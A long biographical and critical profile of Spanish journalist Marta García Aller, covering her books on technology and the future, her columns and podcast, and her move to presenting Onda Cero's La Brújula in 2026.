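# Marta García Aller, Spanish journalist and author on technology

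## Education, newspaper career and teaching

Marta García Aller (Madrid, 1980) is a Spanish journalist who explains economic, social and technological change to a general audience. Since 31 August 2026 she has directed and presented La Brújula ("The Compass"), the weekday evening news and analysis programme on the national radio station Onda Cero. Before that she contributed daily to the station's morning programme, Más de uno, and wrote a column for the online newspaper El Confidencial. She has also taught at two institutions in Madrid and written five books.

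Onda Cero belongs to the media group Atresmedia, as does La Sexta, the television channel where García Aller has been a regular commentator on the political talk show Al Rojo Vivo. In the mornings Onda Cero competes with two larger stations, SER and COPE. While the journalist Carlos Alsina still presented the news hours of Más de uno, the Catalan newspaper Ara reported that he had 1,816,000 listeners, up from 1,544,000, compared with 3,200,000 for SER's programme and 3,093,000 for COPE's. Más de uno was a fairly distant third, but a daily slot on it still meant a very large audience for a business journalist by background.

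How she got into business journalism is harder to establish. Three short biographies cover her working life: one her publisher issued with a book in 2020, one from the Spanish university IE during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a 2026 profile from a French economics conference. None names a degree, a university where she studied or a first job. IE's *Marta García Aller* adds only that she lived in five countries before returning to Madrid, without naming the countries or saying what she did there.

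Her earliest work with a reasonably firm date appeared in Actualidad Económica, a business magazine from Unidad Editorial, which also publishes the national daily El Mundo. It is unclear whether she ever worked for El Mundo itself, since none of the three biographies mentions it. They also don't give her post at the magazine or the years she wrote for it.

The article was "El Gran Hermano que controla Zara" ("The Big Brother controlling Zara"), a report on the Technology Center of Inditex, the clothing group that owns Zara. "Gran Hermano" is both Orwell's Big Brother and the name of the reality show on Spanish television, so readers with no interest in a retailer's computer systems could read the piece as a story about surveillance. According to IE's biography, she "likes inconspicuously writing about economy", presumably a stiff translation of something like "writing about economics without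 it showing", and the Zara headline fits that description. She returned to control through data in her 2020 book *Lo imprevisible* ("The Unpredictable"), but focused there on what escapes it.

The report won the only economic journalism award she is confirmed to have received. IE Business School gave it first prize for the best journalistic work in Spanish media, in the first edition of its prizes for economic journalism in Spain and Portugal, and scheduled the ceremony for 27 May 2016. The finalists in her category came from the magazines Capital and Cambio 16 and the newspaper El País. The prizes went mainly to work on companies' expansion abroad, so the judges may have read her piece as partly about how a multinational runs its business across borders, and not only as a technology story.

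However, IE also employed her as a teacher at some point, and it is unclear whether she was already teaching there in 2016. The jury did extend well beyond the school, with journalists from outlets including the International New York Times, the Chinese broadcaster CCTV and Brazil's Globo News, as well as directors from IE and the airline Lufthansa.

Both IE and her publisher say she has won "some of the most prestigious awards" in the field, but neither names any. The 2016 prize is presumably one of them. She has also won the Salvador de Madariaga Prize, which is for journalism about Europe and so falls outside that field.

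By May 2020 she had moved to El Confidencial and was also contributing to Onda Cero and La Sexta, according to the biography in Editorial Planeta's press sheet for *Lo imprevisible* (2020). She joined at some point between roughly the time of the 2016 prize and May 2020, but no biography gives the date or her first post there. For the later period, Les Rencontres Économiques' conference profile, *Marta GARCIA ALLER*, describes her as a columnist at El Confidencial, a daily contributor to Más de uno, and director and host of the podcast Pausa.

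In July 2026 Carlos Alsina gave up the news hours of Más de uno, the morning programme to which García Aller contributed. For a tribute dated 17 July, she collected messages from listeners about what they would miss (*El emotivo homenaje de Marta García Aller a Carlos Alsina*, 2026). When the new season began on 31 August, Rafa Latorre took over the news hours, Alsina moved to the entertainment part of the programme from ten o'clock, and García Aller started presenting her own programme, La Brújula (Onda Cero, 2026). It aired from 19:00 to 23:30 five days a week (Gómez Villagra, *Marta García Aller adelanta cómo será la nueva temporada de La Brújula*, 2026).

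She worked as both a journalist and a teacher for at least part of this time. In 2020 Editorial Planeta listed her as "profesora asociada" at IE Business School and at ICADE, the business and law faculties of Comillas, a Jesuit university in Madrid. In Spain, a "profesor asociado" is typically a part-time teacher with a main job elsewhere. The title is closer to "adjunct professor", the term Les Rencontres Économiques use, than to the American "associate professor", a senior academic who usually has tenure.

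The biographies disagree about where in IE she taught. Planeta names the business school, the 2026 profile names the School of Human Sciences and Technology, and IE calls her only "an IE professor". She may have taught at both schools, or Planeta may have used the name of the business school, by far the best-known part of IE, for the whole institution. None of the three gives her subject or the years she taught. The 2026 profile says that she "has been" an adjunct professor at IE and ICADE, which suggests past work but doesn't quite rule out that she was still teaching. 2020 is the only year to which both posts can be dated with any confidence.

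## Books on technology and the future

*El fin del mundo tal y como lo conocemos* ("The end of the world ..."; García Aller, 2017) begins with García Aller's students. She had been teaching since 2010, and when she told them about phone boxes and the Larousse encyclopaedia, they looked at her as if she came from another century. In the rest of the book, she likewise tries to understand what is coming by looking at what is about to disappear.

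Editorial Planeta published García Aller's third book in September 2017. It was her third because Planeta counts *Lo imprevisible* (2020) as her fourth, and Les Rencontres Économiques list *Años de perro* ("Dog years") as her fifth. Neither names the first two. Planeta reissued the 2017 book in Mexico in February 2018 as *Las grandes innovaciones que cambiarán tu vida*, so a count of her titles may come to six.

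### The shoulder pads of the present

She starts from endings because people describe new machines in terms of old ones. In 2009 her grandfather, who was nearly 95 and had taught her to type on his Olympia typewriter, asked how many sheets of paper would fit inside her new laptop. Sheets were the only unit that made sense to him. She thinks everyone does something similar with the future, picturing faster phones when there may be no phones at all. But people do understand the things they are about to lose, so she tries to spot the next anachronism, which she calls "las hombreras del presente" (the shoulder pads of the present).

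García Aller fills much of her introduction with failed forecasts, some too optimistic about technology and others too sceptical. Honeywell's kitchen computer of 1969 cost the equivalent of about €60,000, and nobody bought one. In 1995 the astrophysicist Clifford Stoll argued in Newsweek that online shopping would never amount to much. Santiago Carcar, a fellow panellist on La Brújula long before she directed it, had written one of the first reports in El País to mention the internet. He told her how hard it had been in the 1990s to believe that anyone would care. She concludes that she won't try to guess the future in the book, only show trends already under way, and she leaves readers to decide how far to trust the hundred or more experts in it.

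Despite the disclaimer in the introduction, a chapter titled "The end of money" is a forecast, and several of the chapters include dates.

In its press sheet for *El fin del mundo tal y como lo conocemos* (2017), Planeta put the book's idea more boldly, saying that many of today's jobs and devices would soon disappear as video shops, the fax and the USSR had. García Aller makes similar comparisons, which are vivid but don't help much in predicting what will disappear next, because streaming replaced video shops by doing the same job better, while the USSR fell for political reasons. Better technology could also make the steering wheel disappear, but the future of cash, as she found in Sweden, depends on both technology and politics.

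The chapter on shops, which covers the end of the cash register, probably shows the method at its best. She starts with Amazon Go, a trial shop in Seattle where customers took what they wanted and walked out while an app charged them. She then goes back a century to Piggly Wiggly, which Clarence Saunders opened in Memphis in 1916 and which she calls the first supermarket in history. Until then, assistants had fetched the goods for each customer. Saunders let people take goods off the shelves themselves, cut his staff by 70 per cent and charged less, but critics complained that the place was impersonal. The winners weren't obvious at the time either, and a Californian chain, Alpha-Beta, decided that the future lay in shelving groceries alphabetically.

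García Aller expects data to take over from the till. Sensors throughout shops would identify customers and record which aisles they walked down and which box of cereal they picked up and put back. Javier Vello of the consultancy PwC told her that chains wanted to know why somebody spends two minutes in front of one skirt and not another. She discusses Zara under the heading "El Gran Hermano en la trastienda" ("Big Brother in the back room"). This discussion is close enough to her prize-winning report on Inditex to suggest that she reused some of the reporting.

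The end of the cash register and the end of privacy are largely the same forecast, because the sensors that make cash registers unnecessary also end privacy. García Aller also argues that anyone who held a complete record of a person's digital payments could reconstruct that person's whole life. One of the barmen she interviewed in Stockholm disliked the ban on cash for that reason. In the introduction, she calls it very unlikely that the notion of privacy will survive another twenty years, or until about 2037.

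Her argument about conversation is less well supported. She argues that people who are always connected lose the habit of talking in person, and with it some of their empathy. As she puts it, WhatsApp brings distant people closer and pushes away those nearby. In the introduction she supports this with a finding that 46 per cent of people say they couldn't live without their phone. That is good evidence that people are attached to their phones, but it doesn't show that they talk less.

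She uses "the end of languages" to mean that people will understand all languages without effort, as the robot C-3PO does in Star Wars. A year after the book came out, translations still contained mistakes. The Spanish industry association DigitalES summarised her list of vanishing things in a post whose English version, *From electrification to datification* (2018), ends with "oil or flyers". The Spanish word "volantes" means both steering wheels and flyers, and the translator, presumably a machine, chose the wrong meaning.

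Ageing fits the scheme least well. It belongs with the end of the biological clock, when women could become mothers at any age, and the end of death, when people would choose between freezing their brains and digitising them. García Aller calls this the most unsettling prospect of all and notes that major scientists are already working on it. But when the fax and the video shop disappeared, their replacements were already in people's homes. Research is evidence of effort and money, and the history of failed inventions in her own introduction shows that these can achieve little.

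### Two forecasts after nine years

García Aller's forecast about the steering wheel includes more figures than almost any of her others, so it is the easiest to check. She herself predicted that "in the next decade" the streets would fill with self-driving cars, which means by about 2027. She also cited more precise forecasts from Bloomberg, of more than 220 million autonomous vehicles on the world's roads in 2025, and from McKinsey, of fully autonomous cars making up 15 per cent of new vehicles in 2030. BMW and Ford both expected to have theirs ready for the market in 2021. She allowed for human drivers and self-driving cars sharing the roads for at least two decades, perhaps in separate lanes. Cars with steering wheels would survive as a pastime, much as tourists still ride in carriages in Seville.

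The 2025 figure was far off. By then, driverless taxis carried paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but the fleets numbered in the thousands of cars, and practically every car on sale still had a steering wheel. BMW and Ford also missed their date.

There were reasons to doubt the 220 million at the time. She values the same market at about €37 billion, which is less than €170 per vehicle, far too little for a self-driving car. The estimate presumably covered cars with some kind of internet connection or driver assistance and was later mislabelled. It also conflicts with the McKinsey figure a couple of pages later. The world buys very roughly 90 million new vehicles a year, so 15 per cent of them would be 13 or 14 million in 2030, and reaching 220 million at that rate would take about sixteen years. She also cites an estimate from the consultancy Accenture that connected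 cars would prevent about 30,000 road injuries a year and save 720,000 lives. Those numbers must also contain an error, since crashes injure far more people than they kill.

Her explanation of why self-driving cars would prevail holds up better than the dates. She argues that human drivers learn only from their own mistakes, whereas when one networked car fails, the data go to the cloud and can be used to improve every other car. She says it is only a matter of time before algorithms drive better than people. She was also right that safety would be a large part of the case for these cars, since 1.3 million people die on the roads each year and human error is behind about 90 per cent of crashes.

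She was less convincing on what would delay self-driving cars. She expected the technology to be ready long before the traffic laws, and quoted people in the industry who thought governments were wasting time. Yet she also reported the first death in a Tesla on autopilot, in Florida in May 2016, when the car's sensors failed to distinguish a white lorry from the sky. Tesla pointed out that this was one death in more than 200 million kilometres, against an average of one per 96 million with human drivers. But one death is a tiny sample, and a second the following week would have wiped out most of the advantage. García Aller drew a more useful lesson from the crash, that artificial intelligence still had to deal with human unpredictability. This was arguably the chapter's best sentence about timing, but she didn't push back her dates to reflect it.

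The chapter also discusses a moral problem, with some scepticism. She describes an experiment in which 76 per cent of participants thought a self-driving car should sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, but the same people were less willing to buy such a car. She notes that no driving school asks its pupils this question and that hardly any driver will ever face the choice. Programmers, however, have to settle it in advance, so a dilemma that humans could leave to philosophers becomes a design decision. This became the main subject of her next book, published three years later.

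One of García Aller's best sources was the chief executive of a large car company, who spoke to her in Manhattan on condition that she not name him or his company. He expected the car industry to collapse in ten years, as the record industry had, and was comforted that he would be retired and playing golf by then. The evidence so far suggests that the collapse will not come that soon.

Her forecast for cash was more cautious and has proved more accurate. In Stockholm she found that a toy shop, a hotel bar and the buses all refused notes and coins. At one church more than 85 per cent of the collection was digital, and homeless magazine sellers took cards. Sweden expected to be the first country to do away with cash completely, in 2030, and it is too early to judge that forecast. In 2016 John Cryan, then head of Deutsche Bank, made the broader prediction that cash probably wouldn't exist in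 a decade, but in late 2026 people all over Europe still pay with it.

García Aller quoted Cryan but didn't adopt his timetable. She wrote that cash would probably coexist with digital money for decades, like vinyl records, and that it was far from clear when it would end. She pointed to Japan, which had the most robotised economy but where cash still equalled more than 20 per cent of GDP, because after twenty years of crises people didn't trust the country's monetary policy. In Germany, people still made over three quarters of payments in cash. She also questioned the claim that abolishing notes would abolish the black economy, since Sweden's was 18 per cent of GDP and Spain's, with far more cash in circulation, was only 22 per cent.

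The two chapters probably differ because of whom she interviewed. For the one on cars, she spoke mostly to engineers, executives and consultants, nearly all of whom had an interest in the change arriving soon. For the one on cash, she spoke to bankers but also to barmen worried about their tips, and she found evidence against the theory, including a country where it didn't hold and a cabin crew who refused her debit card on the flight home from Stockholm.

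The book evidently sold well, though neither of the organizations that say so is disinterested. Planeta, which published it, describes it as a success in Spain and Latin America, and the Mexican edition is consistent with that. DigitalES, which represents the digital industry, called it one of the best-selling non-fiction books in Spanish and used it to open a series of breakfast debates.

### What computation misses

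Planeta published *Lo imprevisible* on 26 May 2020, about ten weeks after Spain went into lockdown. García Aller can hardly have written the whole book in that time, so she presumably added the pandemic late, as a striking example of an argument she already had. She had sketched that argument in 2017, when she wrote that routines were the easiest part of human behaviour for algorithms to work out and that whims would be harder.

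According to IE's summary, the book argues that the aim of artificial intelligence is to automate everything, but that computation will always miss the unpredictable. Planeta's sheet describes a division of labour in which machines take care of the predictable and humans of everything else. Read literally, IE's version is close to a tautology, because "unpredictable" more or less means "what the prediction missed". The interesting question is how much remains unpredictable, and whether that amount shrinks. The publisher's own examples make the boundary look unstable. By 2020 algorithms already composed music and painted in the style of Rembrandt, and few people would have called either task predictable a generation earlier.

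The book's message mixes two claims that need separate arguments. The first is that some events can't be predicted from past data, however good the algorithm. The second is that some decisions shouldn't be left to calculation, even if the calculation is accurate. If the police had a program that could predict with near certainty who would commit a burglary next month, the first claim would be false for burglary. The second would not be affected, because people would still have to decide whether the state may act against someone who hasn't done anything yet.

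The Covid-19 pandemic supports only the first claim, and only in part. No model trained on the economic or travel data of 2019 would have predicted the events of spring 2020. But experts had warned for years that a pandemic would come, and in 2018 the World Health Organization put an unknown "Disease X" on its list of priority threats. Covid-19 therefore seems to have been predictable as a type of event, though nobody could have given the date, place or virus in advance.

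García Aller answers that seeing something coming doesn't make it predictable unless people can also imagine it. Big changes, she told IE, can feel unreal even while we are living through them. This is convincing as psychology and helps to explain why clear warnings changed so little. But if the warnings existed and people failed to take them in, the failure was human, and the pandemic is poor evidence for a limit on computation. That failure also weakens the division of labour in Planeta's slogan, which put humans in charge of the unpredictable, because they did no better with it than the machines.

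The claim about authority has to rest on her other cases. In an interview with Sergio Parra of Xataka Ciencia, which the Latin American science forum Foro CILAC reposted in English as *Books that inspire us* (2020), she said that programs designed to predict crime were no longer science fiction and that it was urgent to make sure they led to a more just society. She also wanted urgent regulation of robots built for war. She gave a chapter to algorithms that endanger democracy, because social networks promote whatever provokes the most reactions, true or false, and so leave people worse informed and more biased. None of these concerns depends on computers being bad at prediction, and a social network that accurately predicts what will anger its users does harm because of that accuracy.

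She is not against the machines, however. For the book she took a test in which an algorithm compared her vocation and abilities with more than 3,000 professions and suggested careers for her up to 2050. It recommended that she become an analyst of technology and politics, which was more or less her job already, and also a philosopher. The first suggestion isn't very impressive, since the test used her own interests. She gave more weight to the second, telling Foro CILAC's interviewer that people will have to teach machines to act ethically and must first agree on what acting ethically means.

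García Aller told IE that technological humanism was needed more than ever, to help "set the limits of the quantifiable and its effects on society". This can mean a limit on what measurement can capture, which fits the claim about knowledge, or a limit on what anyone ought to measure or decide by measuring, which fits the claim about authority. She seems to want both, but only the second implies anything about what a government or a company should do.

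García Aller came nearest to a practical version of technological humanism when she talked about privacy. In June 2020, countries including South Korea, China, Singapore and Germany were using algorithms to track people's movements during quarantine, with varying respect for privacy. The Brazilian outlet IHU (2020) quoted her comparing the situation to driving without a highway code while still building the traffic lights, crossings and pavements. She wanted people to be careful with the data companies were collecting but to keep using them, because they were badly needed. Her technological humanism therefore allows data collection under rules, but it doesn't specify who should write them or how strict they should be. That is a real gap, because almost everyone who uses such data would agree to rules of some kind.

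García Aller described the period to Parra as an epidemic of uncertainty, in which people reach for populism like an antacid because it offers simple answers. The other half of her advice, meant for individuals, was to get used to unpredictability, look for more variety on their screens and turn them off from time to time. This is sensible but rather small next to the problem, since the networks would still promote the same material to everybody else.

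### *Años de perro*

Her fifth book, *Años de perro*, examines how social, political and technological change has accelerated over the past decade, according to a 2026 profile by Les Rencontres Économiques. The profile lists Planeta as the publisher of the two earlier books but gives no publisher or year for this one, which came out between *Lo imprevisible* in 2020 and the profile. It also doesn't mention artificial intelligence by name, though a book on technological change in those years almost certainly covers it.

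The title was probably familiar to her readers. In the introduction to the 2017 book, García Aller had written that trends were changing people's lives at the speed of "años de perro", with so much going on that each year felt like seven. If she still means the same by it, the title describes how the period feels, which is harder to test than a forecast about cars. She knows that people have felt this way before, and recalls in the same introduction that when promoters presented the plan for a railway between Liverpool and Manchester in 1820, people thought the speed would crush their lungs.

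## Commentary in columns, radio, television and podcasts

In the first half of 2026, García Aller had four regular platforms: a daily radio slot on Más de uno, the podcast Pausa, a column for El Confidencial and television debates on Al Rojo Vivo. The radio slot and podcast are the easiest to follow. Les Rencontres Économiques confirm the column and the debates but give no titles, dates or arguments for either.

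That leaves a gap, especially for the column, where she presumably had the most room to develop her own arguments. She may well have taken a position there on AI and jobs, or on how governments should regulate the technology, but no dated column confirms it. On Al Rojo Vivo, by contrast, which Antonio García Ferreras presents on weekday mornings, a panel of commentators argues about the day's politics, mostly in short replies to one another. None of her appearances there has a confirmed date or subject.

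### A daily slot on Más de uno

Her contributions to Más de uno were short pieces, usually tied to the news, on a programme she did not host. For example, according to the headline of a piece from about September 2025, Óscar Puente, the transport minister, would find it harder to deny the problems on the trains than José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero had found it to deny "that crisis". Onda Cero attached the headline to a photograph of her, which Portillo (2026) reused a year later in *Marta García Aller explica cómo están siendo los preparativos*.

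Zapatero was prime minister when the Spanish economy turned down in 2008, and he avoided the word "crisis" for months. The comparison presumably rests on how people find out that something has gone wrong. Most people learn of a recession slowly, through statistics that a government can dispute, whereas passengers on a stationary train can see the problem for themselves. It is a neat point from an economic journalist, but it concerns how long a denial can last, not whether the railways were actually getting worse.

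García Aller's farewell tribute to Carlos Alsina in July 2026 was much less typical. She told him that "this isn't over" and that his legacy continues. Onda Cero posted the tribute at 9:21 a.m., towards the end of the news hours he was giving up.

### Pausa

El Confidencial's podcast *Pausa* (2023) gave her far more time. It is billed as a conversation every Thursday about the most important things with the people who know most about them, as relaxed as the talk after a Spanish lunch but rigorous. Ana Schulz does the sound design and Antonio Martín coordinates the podcast. It went from episode 143 in mid-January 2026 to episode 158 on 6 May, fifteen episodes in sixteen weeks, so it came out nearly every week. At that rate, with a break each summer, it would have started around the beginning of 2023.

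Its subjects go well beyond technology. In spring 2026 García Aller talked to an ophthalmologist about eyesight and why the brain sometimes invents what people see. She also discussed with the theoretical physicist Alberto Aparici how much science there is in the idea of parallel universes, and whether Spider-Man films and the cartoon *Rick and Morty* explain it well. As with Zara and "Big Brother", she started from something the audience already knew.

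Episode 143, El Confidencial's *Cómo opinar mejor* ("How to have better opinions"), is the closest to García Aller's own profession. The guest was Máriam Martínez-Bascuñán, who teaches political science at the Autonomous University of Madrid and published *El fin del mundo común* ("The end of the common world") in 2025. García Aller asked her why people find it increasingly hard to agree on anything, whether all opinions are equally valid, and whether facts matter more than opinions.

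The episode's introduction begins with a joke that everyone will think something different about what they hear, and that all those opinions together will make up reality. Taken literally, this is false, since the unemployment rate stays the same even if a million people are wrong about it. The title also conflicts with the joke, because learning to have better opinions implies that some opinions are better than others. It is less clear what the two speakers concluded.

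The subject is obviously connected to *Lo imprevisible*, in which García Aller argued that social networks spread whatever provokes a reaction. But the questions in the episode are older than social networks. Martínez-Bascuñán's title presumably alludes to the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that people could disagree usefully only if they shared a world of facts. On that view, the problem begins when people treat facts as one more kind of opinion, and an algorithm can make it worse without having caused it.

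### The Salvador de Madariaga Prize

In 2025, García Aller won the radio category of the 31st Salvador de Madariaga Prize. Margaritis Schinas, a former vice-president of the European Commission, chaired the jury, which met on 17 March. Encarna Samitier of the newspaper 20 minutos won the press category, and Lluís Tovar of Telecinco won the television category. The prize in each category was €15,000, up from €12,000 in 2022. The organisers set the ceremony for 17 June in Zaragoza.

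The jury praised the "depth and modernity" of her radio analyses. It also thought she spotted social changes early and defended, with an independent mind, the values that let people live together. It did not mention Europe in these reasons, which is odd for a prize that rewards journalism about the European Union, especially as it cited Samitier's commitment to European values and Tovar's coverage of EU news. It seems to have honoured García Aller as a general commentator whose values it shared.

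The jury may also not have been fully independent. Its seventeen voting members included Julián Cabrera, Onda Cero's head of news, who had won the radio prize himself in 2022; Rafa Latorre, who was then directing La Brújula; and José Antonio Zarzalejos, who chaired El Confidencial's editorial board. The other two winners also had senior colleagues on the jury, the director of 20 minutos and the head of news at Telecinco. Spanish journalism is small enough that a jury of prominent editors will nearly always include somebody's boss. It is unclear whether any of them recused themselves when a colleague was considered.

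The Diplomat, a Spanish news site on foreign affairs, named the Association of European Journalists, the European Commission's representation in Spain and the European Parliament's office in Madrid as organisers of the award's 2022 edition. All three were still involved in 2025, although by then the Parliament's office was formally a collaborator. Les Rencontres Économiques oversimplify by crediting the award to the Commission alone.

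### From contributor to presenter

The reshuffle that gave García Aller her own programme began with Alsina. On 25 May 2026, Alsina (2026), in *Alsina explica su decisión de dejar de presentar el primer tramo*, told listeners that he was "gastado" (worn out) and that Latorre would take over the news hours, which Alsina had presented for eleven years. Latorre's move left La Brújula without a director. According to Onda Cero's *Operación salida 5x01* (2026), a conversation with the two men recorded in a car, Latorre had brought the programme to its highest audience shares, which would mean that García Aller took it over with more audience to lose than to gain. The claim comes from Latorre's employer and is not supported by figures.

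She and Latorre revealed little in advance. Alsina tried to get details out of them on air on 17 July, his last day with the news, and one of them conceded that there would be "a rearrangement of pieces" (Onda Cero's *Rafa Latorre y Marta García Aller desvelan las primeras pistas*, 2026). At the end of August she told another Onda Cero programme, Una tarde más, that preparing was like being in a laboratory, looking for the right dose of innovation and tradition. Portillo adds that she had to fit in new voices.

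The next day, on La Sexta's afternoon programme Más Vale Tarde, she said she wanted to help listeners understand how the world is changing, Gómez Villagra reported. When the season opened on 31 August, Onda Cero described the job more conventionally, as putting the day's news in order and analysing it. The two aims are compatible but call for different material, since much of what changes the world is not in the day's news. Her four and a half hours on air every weekday evening give her room for both, which her slot on Más de uno never did.

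The job also involves about 22 hours of airtime a week, and it is unclear how much of her other work she kept. Her daily contribution to Más de uno ended in July. Pausa was still appearing in May, before the change, but nothing confirms that it, the column or the debates on Al Rojo Vivo continued after August. She did appear on Más Vale Tarde, but only to promote the new season. The job doesn't rule out a column, since Latorre wrote one for El Mundo while directing La Brújula.

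### Politics in the monologue

García Aller opens the evening's debate with a monologue. Onda Cero posted two of these monologues at about 20:20 in mid-September, so she presumably delivers them around eight, an hour into the programme.

On 17 September, in *Marta García Aller compara las excusas de la gerente del PSOE* (2026), García Aller described three excuses as ways of "escurrir el bulto", or dodging responsibility. The first came from Ana María Fuentes, the manager of the governing Socialist party, who had pointed to Santos Cerdán, its former organisation secretary, who resigned in 2025 during a corruption investigation. The other two came from the regional government of Madrid, under the conservative Isabel Díaz Ayuso, and Pedro Sánchez's national government, which were blaming each other.

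She criticised both main parties in one piece by choosing these three cases, which suits a national news programme. The comparison is weaker because some excuses are true. If Cerdán did what Fuentes suggested, naming him was a relevant answer, and when two governments share responsibility, one may have failed and the other not. A listener would need the details of each case to tell, and grouping the cases by their form tends to draw attention away from those details.

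In her first weeks she also commented on campaign tactics, saying Sánchez had found a new idea of the "trifachito". This is the left's mocking name for an alliance of three right-wing parties, built on "facha", slang for fascist. His version offered voters a choice between people and vultures, which she thought was "not a bad frame" for an election campaign. She was judging whether the slogan would work, not necessarily agreeing with it.

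### AI on La Brújula

The programme covered technology early on. Onda Cero's *Comité de expertas* (2026) ("Committee of experts", in the feminine), a discussion put online in the early hours of 9 September, had presumably aired the evening before. García Aller talked to Ana Freire, a computer scientist who has worked on detecting suicide risk on social media, Cristina Aranda, a linguist in the technology industry, and Violeta Arnaiz, a technology lawyer. In 27 minutes they covered security, employment, mental health, humanoid robots and a possible economic bubble. García Aller was there to ask the questions, so the choice of subjects is evidence of what she thought listeners should hear about, not of her own views.

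Her most direct comment on AI came on Monday 14 September, when the whole station was talking about it. Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned about the technology. Europa Press' *Los CEOs de Anthropic, OpenAI y SpaceX alertan sobre la IA* (2026) lists economic disruption, loss of control and cyberattacks among the dangers. Latorre's monologue that morning was about the shift from fearing that AI would take people's jobs to fearing that it would kill everyone. Alsina, in his new entertainment slot, mourned the dream of never working again while AI paid everyone's social security contributions. On the station's website, Mora (2026) asked in *Qué hay detrás de la advertencia de los responsables del sector* whether the danger was real or the warnings were a manoeuvre.

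García Aller took up the subject in the evening, after many others had already discussed it. In *Marta García Aller señala "a los tres jinetes del apocalipsis"* (2026), she called Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic the three horsemen of the apocalypse. She accused them of saying that AI could kill us all while blaming everybody else for not stopping them. She also suggested that they might find it useful to proclaim a catastrophe, and said that their goal was always profit.

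Onda Cero doesn't report what use she had in mind. People who make this argument usually mean either that a frightening product sounds powerful, which attracts investors, or that strict rules would burden smaller competitors more than the companies asking for them. Both are plausible. The first would matter more in a bubble of the kind she had discussed the week before, since companies would then depend even more on investors' belief in their products.

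But a warning can be true even if the person giving it has a motive. Locksmiths profit from fear of burglary, but burglaries may still be rising, so it makes sense to ask people who don't sell locks. Academic researchers such as Yoshua Bengio have given similar warnings about AI for years without a company's products to promote, so profit can't be the whole explanation.

The charge about blame is stronger because it holds whatever the three men's motives are. Their standard reply is that a company that stopped alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival, so governments have to restrain everyone at once. This isn't absurd, since a fishing captain can sincerely want a quota and keep fishing until there is one. But it is harder to accept from someone who thinks their work might kill everyone, and the more seriously these executives take their own warnings, the more they have to explain.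 García Aller seems to have identified this problem, three days before she accused Spanish politicians of much the same thing.

In this monologue she criticised those warning of the danger, but did not make her wider position clear. She may think the danger is exaggerated, or that it is real and the companies are hypocritical. It is also unclear which rules she would want, beyond the regulation she had called for in 2020.

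On 4 October, she looked back on her first month in an interview with Julia en la onda, the station's weekend programme, and discussed how frantic the news had become, with one "historic" day after another. She said that the way people used to live without mobiles now looks like science fiction (Onda Cero's *Lo que parece ahora ciencia ficción es cómo vivíamos sin móvil*, 2026). Her students had reacted to phone boxes in much the same way a decade earlier. This is a good observation about how quickly people forget life before a device, but it leaves open whether they will get used to AI as easily.

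On Wednesdays La Brújula also has a technology slot, in which Lucía Gómez Aguilera gives her own views. In October she proposed that listeners go on an "information diet" before the elections and cut out AI chatbots because of their biases, hoaxes and invented facts (Onda Cero's *Dieta de recorte de IA*, 2026). The week before, she had spent ten minutes on the people who train and check AI models, and on technologies that looked like magic but hid a lot of human work (Onda Cero's *El mago del bot*, 2026). Amazon employed people in India to check some of the purchases in its shops without tills, a well-known example that Gómez Aguilera may or may not have mentioned. García Aller had opened her 2017 chapter on the end of the cash register with those shops.
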